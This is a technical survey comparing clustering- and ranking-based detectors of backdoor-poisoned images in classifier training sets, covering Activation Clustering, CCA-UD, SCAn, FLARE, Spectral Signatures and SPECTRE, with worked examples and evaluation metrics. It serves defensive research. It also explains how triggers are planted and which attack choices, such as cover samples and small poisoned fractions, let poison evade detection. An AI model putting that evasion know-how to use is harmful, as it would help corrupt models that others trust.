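# Comparing clustering-based detectors of backdoor-poisoned images: evaluation design and metrics

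## What a poisoned-sample detector does and how it is tested

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker usually puts altered images into its training set. The network trained on them behaves normally on ordinary images but outputs a class the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A poisoned-sample detector is a program that searches the training set for the altered images so that whoever trains the network can discard them. Many detectors examine the numbers a trained network computes internally for each image, and either cluster the images of each class by those numbers or rank them by how unusual those numbers are. To compare detectors, researchers put their own altered images into public datasets and count how many each detector finds.

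Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets*, and their best-known example is a street-sign classifier. They superimposed a small picture, the trigger, on stop signs in the training data and relabelled those signs as speed limits. The trigger was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The resulting networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. One network made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck to it. On unaltered signs, the network with the yellow-square backdoor averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. The usual safeguard, testing on held-out images, reveals almost nothing about the backdoor because those images do not contain the trigger.

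### A backdoor in CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds, trucks and frogs, with 50,000 training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label images as "bird", the target class, whenever they contain a small white square. The attacker picks 500 training images from the other nine classes, adds a white square of 3 by 3 pixels near the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". Those 500 are the poisoned samples, and the other 49,500 are the clean samples. The training set now has 5,500 images labelled "bird". Poisoned samples make up 1% of the whole training set (the global poisoning rate) and about 9.1% of the images labelled "bird" (the within-class poisoned fraction). Some experimenters, including Gu and colleagues, add altered copies and keep the originals, which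 changes these figures only slightly.

During training, the network learns to rely on the white square because it predicts the 500 false labels perfectly, while the rest of the picture is little help: a truck does not look like a bird. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, ran nearly the same attack and averaged the results over five training runs. The poisoned networks assigned 91.7% of test images with the square to the target class, while networks trained on unaltered data did so for 3.9%. On ordinary test images, the poisoned networks were right 76.8% of the time and the others 77.9%. Both accuracies are low for CIFAR-10 because Tamang used a small network and trained it briefly. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, report about 95% for ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network.

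The 91.7% is an attack success rate, or ASR: the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. If *f* is the model, *T* the operation that adds the trigger, *t* the target class and *y* the true class of an image *x*, then

ASR = Pr[ *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t* | *y* ≠ *t* ].

In CIFAR-10, the condition *y* ≠ *t* leaves 9,000 of the 10,000 test images. Without it, the 1,000 real birds would count as successes whenever the model classified them correctly, and even a model with no backdoor could have an ASR close to 10%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test images. An attacker wants a high ASR so that the backdoor works, and high clean accuracy so that it goes unnoticed. Studies differ in which images they use to measure ASR. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, relabelled images of one chosen class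 as another, such as planes as birds, and tested the backdoor on 1,000 images of the source class.

The bird example is a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned samples come from other classes and carry a false label. Its weakness is that anyone who looks at a poisoned sample sees a truck labelled "bird". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 poisoned samples among 50,000 training images, then trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the training images by how badly their labels fitted. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, enough for a human inspector to notice the attack.

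A clean-label attack avoids this by altering images of the target class and leaving their labels correct. It is harder to carry out because the network can learn to recognise correctly labelled images without using the trigger. When Turner and colleagues added only the trigger to such images, the network mostly ignored it, and even at 25% poisoning only one class passed 50% ASR. They then slightly distorted the images before adding the trigger, which made the images hard to classify and led the network to rely on the trigger. Some papers call the two kinds of attack "corrupted-label" and "label-consistent". The difference matters to a detector because a patched truck labelled as a bird differs from ordinary bird images in both its subject and its patch, while a patched bird differs only in the patch and perhaps the distortion.

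### What the attacker and the defender can do

A threat model states what the attacker and the defender can each do and what each knows. In *BadNets* the attacker trains the network and can change anything before handing it over, including the finished weights. Work on poisoned-sample detection assumes a weaker attacker. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) lets the attacker alter some fraction of the training images and their labels, but not the training process or the final model. Its examples are a dishonest data curator, a malicious crowdworker and a compromised data source. Tran and colleagues also let the attacker know the network's architecture and training algorithm.

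The defender has the full training set and the trained model, and can inspect everything inside the model. In Tamang's version, which is typical, the defender does not know the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate. Yang and colleagues add that the defender does not know whether anyone has poisoned the data. They also give the defender a few trusted images of each class (30 in their main experiments), whereas Chen and colleagues presented not needing such images as a chief merit of their method.

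The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then uses it to inspect that data. The network has probably learned the backdoor, and the detectors depend on this because it makes the poisoned samples stand out. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations, and the list at a chosen layer is the image's representation. In Tamang's CIFAR-10 experiments, it has 8,192 entries. Chen and colleagues reasoned that the network labels a real bird and a patched truck "bird" for different reasons: the bird activates features the network associates with birds, while the truck activates truck features together with the trigger. If so, the two should form distinguishable groups in the representations of the "bird" class, an assumption known as latent separability. When Tran and colleagues also tried their detector on raw pixels, the poisoned samples did not stand out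 enough to find.

### Three questions under one name

"Backdoor detection" can mean finding the poisoned samples in a training set, finding the class that the attacker targeted, or deciding whether a given model has a backdoor. Clustering-based detectors of poisoned images are built to find the samples, but the literature does not distinguish these three tasks very well. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, uses "backdoor detection" only for deciding whether a model has a backdoor, and "malicious sample detection" for finding the samples. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) uses "sample-level" for defences that inspect incoming images after deployment, so in its terms a detector of poisoned training samples is a "training-dataset-level" defence.

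The names of the metrics also don't show whether a detector classifies images or whole models. *HalluProbe* (2026), a method for models that process both images and text, reports precision and recall, but it classifies whole trained models, and each test set contains 24 poisoned and 24 clean ones. Missing one poisoned model lowers recall by about 4 percentage points, whereas missing one of the 500 patched images in the bird example lowers it by 0.2. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a contest task in which entrants also had to classify networks, not images, as backdoored or clean, using only the networks' parameters and a small set of clean images.

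Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others. A defender who learns that "bird" is the target class still has to find the 500 poisoned samples among its 5,500 images, because discarding the whole class would also remove every real bird. Poisoned samples in a training set can fail to plant a backdoor, as in Turner and colleagues' first clean-label attempt. A model trained on clean data can also have a backdoor if the attacker edited its weights directly.

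Many sample detectors must identify the poisoned class before they can find the poisoned samples, so a single score can mix failures at both steps. Yang and colleagues tested an older detector, SCAn, against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. In seven cases it did not identify the poisoned class, and they entered no result. They report that SCAn found 40.0% of poisoned samples on average, counting those seven cases as zero. On the other five attacks, it found between 90% and 100%. The low average therefore comes mainly from failures to identify the class.

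SCR, the paper's own method, also picks out suspicious classes before it flags any samples. Without that step, it found poisoned samples just as well, but the average share of clean samples it wrongly flagged rose from under 2% to between 47% and 63%, depending on the dataset.

### One benchmark run

In a benchmark, the experimenter runs both the attack and the detector. For the attack, the experimenter patches and relabels the 500 images and saves a record of which ones they were, often called the ground-truth mask. The detector must never have access to this record. Tamang's software enforces this by passing the record only to the stage that scores the detector's results.

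The experimenter then trains a network on all 50,000 images and checks that the backdoor works. If the network never learned the trigger, its representations may hold no trace of the attack, so a detector that finds nothing has not really failed. Guo and colleagues accept an attack only if its ASR exceeds 90% and clean accuracy stays within one percentage point of an unpoisoned model's. Yang and colleagues require an ASR above 80% in their main comparison. Tamang's attack at 1% poisoning would meet both ASR thresholds, but it lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points, slightly more than Guo and colleagues allow. Such rules also affect the results because they restrict the comparison to attacks that succeeded. Yang and colleagues left three of their four clean-label attacks out of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet experiments because none of the three reached the required ASR there.

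Next, the experimenter runs every training image through the trained network and stores the resulting representations, grouped by label. The detector receives ten groups, nine slightly smaller than before the poisoning and one with 5,500 members. For each image, it returns either a verdict or a suspicion score, which needs a cut-off to become a verdict.

The evaluator checks the record of which images were poisoned only after the detector has finished flagging. Suppose the detector flagged 600 images and 480 of them are poisoned. It found 96% of the poisoned samples (its true positive rate, or recall), and 80% of the images it flagged are poisoned (its precision). The other 120 flagged images are clean, which is 0.24% of all clean samples (its false positive rate).

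Many evaluations, including Tamang's, stop there. Tran et al. and Yang et al. also delete the flagged images, train a new network from scratch on the rest, and measure ASR and clean accuracy again. In the example, 49,400 images remain, 20 of them poisoned. The detection score doesn't measure whether those 20 are enough to plant the backdoor again.

A single run is weak evidence because training is partly random and one target class may be easier than another. Tamang repeated each setting with five random seeds and included runs with no poisoning, in which anything the detector flags is a false alarm. Yang and colleagues averaged ten runs per setting. Guo and colleagues created 160 poisoned training sets per attack on MNIST's handwritten digits by combining 16 levels of poisoning with each of the ten digits as target class.

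### The datasets

Most of this work uses a few small public datasets. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the defences in their survey were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about a fifth of the papers used the far larger ImageNet-1K.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | about 6,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing | 10 | 6,000 |
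| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 10 | 5,000 |
| GTSRB, subset chosen by Guo and colleagues | traffic signs | 16 | 1,200 |
| CIFAR-100 | everyday objects and animals | 100 | 500 |
| Tiny ImageNet | objects and animals | 200 | 500 |
| ImageNet-1K | objects and animals | 1,000 | over 1,000 on average |
| PneumoniaMNIST | chest X-rays | 2 | 1,214 and 3,494 |

The last column matters because these detectors work on one class at a time. In CIFAR-10, 500 patched and relabelled images sit among 5,000 clean ones in the target class, but in CIFAR-100, which also has 50,000 training images, they would sit among only 500. Class size also limits clean-label attacks, which can only alter images that already belong to the target class. Abad and colleagues point out that poisoning an entire CIFAR-100 class affects only 1% of the dataset, and on ImageNet-1K a whole class was too small to match the poisoning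 rates they used for other attacks.

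## Detectors that split each class into clusters

Activation Clustering (Chen et al., 2018) splits the images of each class into two clusters, then checks whether one of them is poisoned. Later papers often use it as a baseline, and several detectors follow the same two steps but split the classes or evaluate the clusters differently.

### Activation Clustering step by step

Once the defender has trained a network on the suspect data, the method has four steps:

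1. Run every training image through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output.
2. Group these activations by class label.
3. Within each group, reduce the activations to 10 numbers per image with independent component analysis (ICA), which rewrites data as a combination of statistically independent signals.
4. Split each group in two with k-means, a clustering algorithm for which the user sets the number of clusters, k. Here k is 2.

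Chen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer because this gave better detection on MNIST than including earlier layers. They reduced the activations to 10 components because k-means relies on distances, which are a poor guide to which points are close together in very high-dimensional spaces. Six or 14 components worked about as well. The paper's text describes grouping images by label, but its pseudocode groups them by the class the network predicts, so the groupings differ for any training image that the network gets wrong.

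k-means with k = 2, or 2-means, starts from two centres and assigns every point to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The aim is to make the sum of squared distances between points and their centres as small as possible. Two centres almost always fit better than one, even when the points form a single group, so 2-means returns two clusters for a clean class too. Guo and colleagues note that it tends to cut a homogeneous group into two clusters of about equal size.

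### 2-means on one-dimensional classes

Suppose each image's representation is a single number, and a class has ten clean images with the values 1, 2, ..., 10. 2-means puts 1 to 5 in one cluster and 6 to 10 in the other, with centres at 3 and 8. The sum of squared distances drops from 82.5 with one centre to 20 with two, although the class contains no real groups.

With two poisoned samples added at 20 and 21, the algorithm starts again from centres at 3 and 8. The images from 6 to 10 initially share a cluster with the poisoned samples, and its mean is 11.6. The midpoint between the centres is now 7.3, so 6 and 7 switch to the lower cluster. The upper centre moves to 13.6, then 15, then 17 as more clean images leave its cluster, and the algorithm stops with all ten clean images in one cluster and both poisoned samples in the other.

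If the poisoned samples are at 12 and 13 instead, a gap still separates them from the clean images, but splitting at that gap is no longer best by the k-means criterion. It gives a sum of squared distances of 83, while splitting between 6 and 7 gives 44.3 and puts the two poisoned samples in a cluster with four clean images.

### Three rules for choosing the poisoned cluster

Because 2-means splits every class, the defender needs a rule for deciding which clusters, if any, to discard. Chen and colleagues proposed three.

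Exclusionary reclassification removes a cluster from the training set, trains a new network on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the removed images. The cluster's score is *l*/*p*, where *l* is the number of removed images that the new network assigns to their given label and *p* is the number it assigns to the most common other class. The method labels the cluster clean if the score is above a threshold, 1 by default, and poisoned if it is below. If the removed images are trucks labelled "bird", a network that has never seen the trigger should classify most of them as trucks, which also identifies the class they came from.

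The score is less decisive when the poisoned samples come from many classes, because *p* counts only one of them. If 2-means perfectly isolated the 500 patched images in the CIFAR-10 example, *l* would be about 20, because Tamang's unpoisoned networks assigned 3.9% of patched images from other classes to the target class. If all 500 were trucks and the network classified the other 480 correctly, the score would be 20/480, or 0.04. If they came equally from nine classes, *p* would be about 53 and the score about 0.37, which is nine times higher but still below 1. Clean-label attacks are a more serious problem because a patched bird is still a bird, so the new network will probably label it "bird" and the score will be high.

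The relative-size rule needs no new network. The defender decides on the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned and treats any cluster smaller than that as poisoned. The rule misses attacks that poison more than that share.

The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For an image *i*, let *a*(*i*) be its mean distance to the other images in its own cluster and *b*(*i*) its mean distance to the images in the other cluster. Then

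*s*(*i*) = ( *b*(*i*) − *a*(*i*) ) / max( *a*(*i*), *b*(*i*) ),

and the score of the class is the average of *s*(*i*) over all its images. It is close to 1 for two compact, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters that run into each other. If the score is high, the defender flags the smaller cluster, on the assumption that less than half of the class is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggested setting the threshold from trusted data where possible, and otherwise between 0.10 and 0.15.

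For the one-dimensional classes, the sizes and silhouette scores are:

| Poisoned values | Clusters | Sizes | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1–5 and 6–10 | 5 and 5 | 0.56 |
| 20, 21 | 1–10 and 20–21 | 10 and 2 | 0.78 |
| 12, 13 | 1–6 and 7–13 | 6 and 6 | 0.54 |

Even the clean class scores far above 0.15, because splitting a line of points in the middle gives two fairly compact clusters. The suggested threshold comes from representations with ten dimensions and doesn't apply to other numbers of dimensions.

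When the poisoned samples are at 12 and 13, all three rules fail. The clusters are equal in size, and the silhouette score is slightly lower than for the clean class. Exclusionary reclassification gives a score of 2 (*l* = 4, *p* = 2) if the new network classifies all six images in the upper cluster correctly and both poisoned samples come from the same class. The rules can work only if 2-means has separated most of the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

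### The results from 2018

In the original tests of Activation Clustering, 2-means separated poisoned images from clean ones. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each MNIST class, and the method reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 99.96%. The same ICA and 2-means applied to raw pixels reached 15.8%, so the network's representations were essential. With 33% of each class poisoned, the raw-pixel score rose to 86.4%, which fits the tendency of 2-means to miss small groups.

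To test whether natural variety within a class would mislead the method, they also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. 2-means could have separated the 7s from the 9s, but the F1 score was 99.68%. Their explanation is that the network had no reason to learn the difference between digits that share a label, but still had to distinguish 4s, 5s and 6s from the merged class. On LISA, a set of traffic-sign images, the F1 score was 100% at both 15% and 33% poisoning. They could not plant a backdoor in LISA at 10% or less.

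The decision rules were less reliable. Chen and colleagues compared clean and poisoned versions of ten classes from MNIST, LISA and a set of film reviews. Silhouette scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 for the clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for the poisoned ones. A threshold of 0.12 would have cleared every clean class but missed two of the ten poisoned ones, while one of 0.10 would have wrongly flagged three clean classes. The LISA class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

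Cluster sizes also overlapped between clean and poisoned classes. Most clean classes split fairly evenly, but the digit 4 and the merged class split 70/30. The warning-sign class, 30% of which was poisoned, split 71/29, so cluster size alone could not distinguish it from the clean 4s.

Only exclusionary reclassification separated all ten pairs, with scores of at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. Chen and colleagues recommended it as the best automatic rule and suggested showing the defender an average of the images in each cluster as a final check. These results come from dirty-label attacks that poisoned roughly a tenth or more of the class, so they provide little evidence about smaller poisoned fractions or clean-label attacks.

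### CCA-UD: clusters by density

CCA-UD, a detector by Guo and colleagues, still works on one class at a time but replaces both the splitting step and the decision step. It reduces the representations to two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together, and then clusters them with DBSCAN, which finds dense regions and does not need the number of clusters in advance.

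DBSCAN has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A point with at least that many points within the radius, counting itself, is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other points within the radius of those core points. Points that aren't within the radius of any core point are outliers. CCA-UD uses a radius of 0.8 and a minimum of 20 points, and flags all outliers as poisoned.

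In the one-dimensional example, DBSCAN with a radius of 1.5 and a minimum of two points would link each value in the clean class to the next and return a single cluster. With poisoned samples at 12 and 13, it would return 1 to 10 as one cluster and the poisoned pair as another, because the distance from 10 to 12 exceeds the radius. This is the case that 2-means gets wrong. However, the result depends on the settings, since a radius of 2 would merge all the samples into one cluster.

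A clean class can still split into several dense regions, so CCA-UD tests whether each cluster contains features that act as a trigger. It computes the cluster's centroid (the mean of its full representations, before UMAP) and subtracts the mean representation of some trusted images of the same class. For a cluster of patched birds, this removes what birds have in common and leaves mainly the trigger. CCA-UD then adds the difference to the representations of trusted images from all other classes and passes the results through the rest of the network. If the network classifies most of them as "bird", CCA-UD flags the whole cluster. A clean cluster's centroid should be close to the trusted mean, so adding the difference should change few predictions.

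Unlike exclusionary reclassification, this test needs no retraining and can work on clean-label attacks. It requires trusted images from every class, and Guo and colleagues set its threshold for a false positive rate of about 5% on those images. On MNIST with a small square trigger, CCA-UD found 98.3% of the poisoned samples on average and flagged about 5% of the clean images in both the target class and the others. At that false positive rate, a defender in the CIFAR-10 example would discard about 2,500 clean images to remove 500 poisoned ones.

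### SCAn: one group or two

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, started from an attack that makes the two groups in the target class overlap. The attacker adds cover samples, which are images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to combine the trigger with the content of the image instead of relying on the trigger alone. On GTSRB's traffic signs, they used 800 poisoned samples from one class and 400 cover samples from two others. When they ran Activation Clustering on the resulting networks, the silhouette scores no longer separated the target class from the clean ones.

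Their own detector, SCAn, compares each class with a model of how images vary in general. It treats a representation *r* as the sum of two parts,

*r* = *μ* + *ε*,

where *μ* is common to all images of a class and *ε* is the variation between individual images, due for example to lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that *ε* has the same distribution in every class and estimates its covariance matrix, *S*, from trusted images.

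For each class, SCAn then fits a one-group model, with a single *μ*, and a two-group model, with means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and the same covariance *S* around both. To fit the two-group model, it assigns the images to two groups at random, computes the means, and draws the boundary that best separates them. It then reassigns the images according to that boundary and repeats. The boundary is perpendicular to

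*v* = *S*⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂).

The factor *S*⁻¹ gives little weight to directions in which the images of every class vary a lot, whereas 2-means treats all directions alike. Finally, a likelihood-ratio test checks how much better the two-group model explains the class. The usual statistic is

Λ = 2 ( log *L*₂ − log *L*₁ ),

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the probability densities of the observed representations under the one-group and two-group models. If Λ is large enough, SCAn reports the class as contaminated.

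A simplified version for the one-dimensional classes takes the variance of the clean class, 8.25, as known. Λ is then the reduction in the sum of squared distances divided by 8.25. This gives (82.5 − 20)/8.25, or 7.6, for the clean class and (164.7 − 44.3)/8.25, or 14.6, for the class with poisoned samples at 12 and 13. The statistic is nearly twice as high for the poisoned class, although the silhouette score was slightly lower. But the two groups are the same groups of six that 2-means produced, so SCAn could correctly report the class as contaminated and still fail to isolate the poisoned samples.

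The assumption about *ε* is plausible for faces and traffic signs, which Tang and colleagues had in mind, but less obvious for CIFAR-10, since frogs and trucks don't vary in the same ways. Guo and colleagues add that SCAn fails against triggers that differ from image to image, probably because such triggers change the variation within the poisoned group. With representations of 9,216 numbers, SCAn ran for more than seven days on a desktop processor, and they left it out of their Fashion-MNIST comparison.

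### FLARE: all layers, all classes together

Activation Clustering, CCA-UD and SCAn examine one layer and one class at a time. *FLARE* (2024) presents a detector that combines all layers and clusters the whole training set at once. It is meant to handle attacks with many target classes, including all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger makes the model assign images from each class to a different class.

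Researchers disagree about which layer to use. Chen and colleagues got their best results from the last hidden layer, while Guo and colleagues found that the choice made little difference once they used UMAP. In *FLARE*'s CIFAR-10 experiments, an all-to-all attack with a patch trigger left poisoned samples visibly separate from clean ones in shallow and middle layers, but less so in deeper layers. With a trigger that warps the image, poisoned samples were hard to distinguish in most layers.

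FLARE measures how unusual an image's activations are throughout the network. A convolutional layer outputs grids of numbers called feature maps, and a batch-normalisation layer stores the mean and variance of each map. FLARE uses these statistics to convert every value in a map into a probability density, which is low for both unusually large and unusually small values. It then represents the image as a list of the lowest density from each map, across all layers.

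UMAP then reduces these representations, and HDBSCAN, a hierarchical relative of DBSCAN, clusters them. HDBSCAN uses no fixed radius. It raises the required density, *λ*, and records when each cluster appears and when it breaks up, which gives a tree of clusters. FLARE defines the stability of a cluster as

*κ* = *λ*(end) − *λ*(start),

the range of densities over which the cluster stays in one piece. It takes the two branches at the root of the tree and flags the more stable one. Poisoned samples share a trigger and should stay together at densities where the clean images have already broken up into smaller groups. HDBSCAN's usual measure of stability adds up a contribution from every member, which favours large clusters, so FLARE uses only the two densities.

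Clean images can also form compact clusters, because deeper layers sort them by class. To prevent this, FLARE drops layers one by one from the end of the network until the stability of the larger branch, *κ*, exceeds a threshold (0.02 by default). In one experiment, this step reduced the false positive rate from 20.15% to 0.00%. Thresholds from 0.01 to 0.03 gave nearly identical results in five attacks, but at 0.04 the false positive rate under a clean-label attack rose to 33.89%.

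Like 2-means, FLARE always produces two clusters and flags one, even when the data are clean. Every flagged image is then a false positive, so the size of the flagged cluster matters. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, FLARE flagged 0.01% of the images (about five), while Activation Clustering flagged 7.31%. On unpoisoned Tiny ImageNet, however, FLARE flagged 2.89% (nearly 2,900 images), while Activation Clustering flagged only 0.49%.

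### Outputs and assumptions about size

The four detectors return different things, and they rely on different assumptions about how many samples are poisoned.

| Detector | Output | Assumption about size | Trusted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | two clusters per class and a verdict on each class or cluster | poisoned samples are a minority of their class (size and silhouette rules) | optional |
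| CCA-UD | any number of clusters per class and a verdict on each | none about which cluster is larger | required |
| SCAn | a verdict on each class and two groups within it | poisoned samples are a minority of their class | required |
| FLARE | two clusters for the whole dataset, no class verdict | clean samples are a majority of the whole dataset | not needed |

SCAn's likelihood-ratio test does not depend on which group is larger, but in their comparison Guo and colleagues then assume that the smaller group is the poisoned one. If poisoned samples outnumber clean ones in a class, SCAn can correctly identify the class as infected but flag the wrong images. Tang and colleagues presented SCAn mainly as a way to find infected classes, but others also score it on individual samples. For example, the implementation in the public benchmark BackdoorBench, *detection pretrain.scan*, computes true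 and false positive rates.

CCA-UD makes no assumption about which cluster is larger, but a group of fewer than 20 poisoned samples cannot form a cluster. DBSCAN will either treat such samples as outliers, which CCA-UD flags anyway, or attach them to a cluster of clean images. FLARE does make an assumption about size, because the step that drops layers treats the larger branch as clean. This is a weaker requirement than a clean majority in every class, because an attacker could poison most of one CIFAR-10 class and still alter only a small part of the dataset.

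## Detectors that rank samples by an outlier score

Ranking detectors score every image in a class by how unusual its representation is, and the defender chooses how many of the highest-scoring images to discard. With 2-means clustering, the defender can't control the sizes of the two clusters. Researchers often compare ranking detectors with clustering because both use the same representations and usually rely on latent separability. Tamang combines Spectral Signatures, a ranking detector, with Activation Clustering.

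### Spectral Signatures

Spectral Signatures, the detector of Tran and colleagues, takes each class in turn and looks for the direction in which its representations vary most. It subtracts the class mean *r̄* from every representation and puts the results in a matrix with one row per image. The matrix's top right singular vector, *v*, is the unit vector along which the images are most spread out. The outlier score of image *i* is

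*τ*(*i*) = ( (*r*(*i*) − *r̄*) · *v* )²,

its squared distance from the class mean, measured along *v* only. The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples and removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images.

In the one-dimensional classes used earlier, *v* has only one possible direction, so the score is the squared distance from the mean. With ten clean images at 1 to 10 and poisoned samples at 12 and 13, the mean is 6.7. The highest scores belong to 13 (40.1), 1 (32.1), 12 (28.4) and 2 (21.8). A defender who assumes two poisoned samples removes the top three images and catches both poisoned ones, whereas 2-means failed on this class. Removing only two images would have missed the poisoned sample at 12, because the clean image at 1 scores higher.

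The method removes as many images from a clean class as from a poisoned one. Tran and colleagues apply it to every class, so with an assumed limit of 500 poisoned images, it removes 750 images from each CIFAR-10 class, or 7,500 in total. At least 7,000 of these are clean if the limit is correct.

A detector can rank samples well and still miss most of the poisoned ones if its cut-off lets it flag too few images. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, put 5,000 poisoned samples into CIFAR-10. Their published rates imply that Spectral Signatures flagged only about 1,425 images in most runs, so it could have found at most 28.5% of the poisoned samples. Against an attack that blends a faint cartoon into each poisoned image, it found 28.0% of them and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the clean images. Almost every image it flagged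 was poisoned, so it might have found many more if it had flagged more images.

### When the top direction finds the poison

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the ranking works. Let *D* be the distribution of clean representations in the class and *W* the distribution of poisoned ones, with means *μ*(*D*) and *μ*(*W*). Let *ε* be the poisoned fraction of the class, which must be below one half (SCAn's *ε* meant something else), and let *σ*² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

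‖*μ*(*D*) − *μ*(*W*)‖² ≥ 6*σ*²/*ε*,

some cut-off along *v* separates the groups, with less than a fraction *ε* of each on the wrong side.

The proof starts from the covariance of the whole class. If Δ is the difference between the two means, this covariance is

(1 − *ε*)Σ(*D*) + *ε*Σ(*W*) + *ε*(1 − *ε*)ΔΔᵀ,

where Σ(*D*) and Σ(*W*) are the covariances of the two groups. The first two terms together add at most *σ*² to the variance in any direction. The third adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)‖Δ‖² along Δ and nothing at right angles to it. When the means are far enough apart, the third term dominates, so the direction of greatest variance has to lie close to Δ. Under the stated condition, the means are at least 2*σ*/√*ε* apart along *v*. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction *ε* of either group lies more than *σ*/√*ε* from its own mean, so a cut-off about halfway between the means separates most of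 the two groups. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise it.

With 500 poisoned samples among 5,000 clean ones, *ε* is 1/11 and the means must be at least 8.1*σ* apart. With 125 poisoned samples, they must be at least 15.7*σ* apart. The condition therefore guarantees that the method will find a smaller attack only if the means are farther apart.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned planes to the bird class, the class mean moved by 6.2 and the top singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. If they added 500 planes, the means of the clean and poisoned images were about 68 apart, and the clean images had a standard deviation of about 17 in their widest direction. That separation is 4*σ*, half of what the condition requires. The method still worked in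 their tests. With 250 or 500 poisoned samples added to a CIFAR-10 class, at most 57 remained after the removal step, and in most runs no more than one did.

More variety among the clean images should make the task harder by raising *σ*. One experiment tested this by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and adding poisoned images of cars to it. The method removed every poisoned sample in all eight runs.

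### SPECTRE: rescaling the class first

In the separability condition, *σ*² must be at least as large as each group's variance in the direction where that group varies most, even if the poisoned samples differ from the clean ones in another direction. Suppose each representation has two coordinates, and the clean samples have a variance of 100 in the first and 1 in the second. Poisoned samples make up one eleventh of the class and have the same variances, but their mean is shifted by 9, or nine standard deviations, in the second coordinate. The variance of the whole class is 100 in the first coordinate and 7.7 in the second, so Spectral Signatures ranks the samples by the first coordinate, in which the two groups have the same distribution.

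Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that poisoned samples often differ from clean ones in such low-variance directions. They relabelled CIFAR-10 trucks as deer, using one altered pixel as the trigger. Spectral Signatures removed 471 poisoned samples when there were 500, but only 103 when there were 250 and none when there were 125. Another workaround is to score samples on several top singular vectors, as in a variant for models of code described in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025). This can still fail if the clean samples vary more in all those directions than the poisoned samples do in the direction that sets them apart.

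SPECTRE rescales the class so that the clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction, an operation called whitening:

*h* = Σ̂^(−1/2) ( *r* − *μ̂* ),

where *μ̂* and Σ̂ are estimates of the clean samples' mean and covariance. In the two-coordinate example, this divides the first coordinate by 10. The variances of the class are now 1 and 7.7, so the top direction is the one that separates the groups. The squared distance between the means is 81 before and after whitening, but the separability condition requires 6,600 before and only 66 after.

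The defender doesn't know which samples are clean, so SPECTRE has to estimate the clean samples' covariance from the whole class. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the class would give every direction a variance of 1, so no direction would stand out. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, which searches for a quadratic function of the data that varies more than it would if the data were Gaussian. It drops the samples with the most extreme values of that function and repeats the process until the excess variation is small. In the test with 125 poisoned samples, SPECTRE removed none of them without whitening, 51 with the ordinary covariance and 124 with the robust estimate.

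### Choosing the dimension and the score

In theory, the number of samples the robust estimator needs grows with the square of the dimension. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 dimensions and about 5,000 images per class, so they first projected the class onto its top *k* singular vectors. If *k* is too small, the projection can lose the direction that separates the groups. If it is too large, the projection includes directions where the clean data are far from Gaussian, which distorts the estimate. One attack with 31 poisoned samples required *k* to be at least 85, while a clean-label attack with 500 required at most 55.

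SPECTRE therefore tries many values of *k*. For each, it removes the usual 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples, whitens the whole class using the covariance of the remaining samples, and calculates the average outlier score. It keeps the *k* with the highest average, because the poisoned samples stand out most when they have not influenced the covariance. With *k* fixed at 20 or 100, SPECTRE removed almost none of the poisoned samples in at least one attack. When it chose *k* automatically, it always removed at least 87%. SPECTRE also uses this average to identify the target class, and it was correct for every attack with an ASR above 33%.

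The score itself, called the quantum entropy score after a term in the optimisation problem behind it, is

*τ* = *h*ᵀ*Qh* / Tr(*Q*), with *Q* = exp( *α*(Σ̃ − *I*) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) ).

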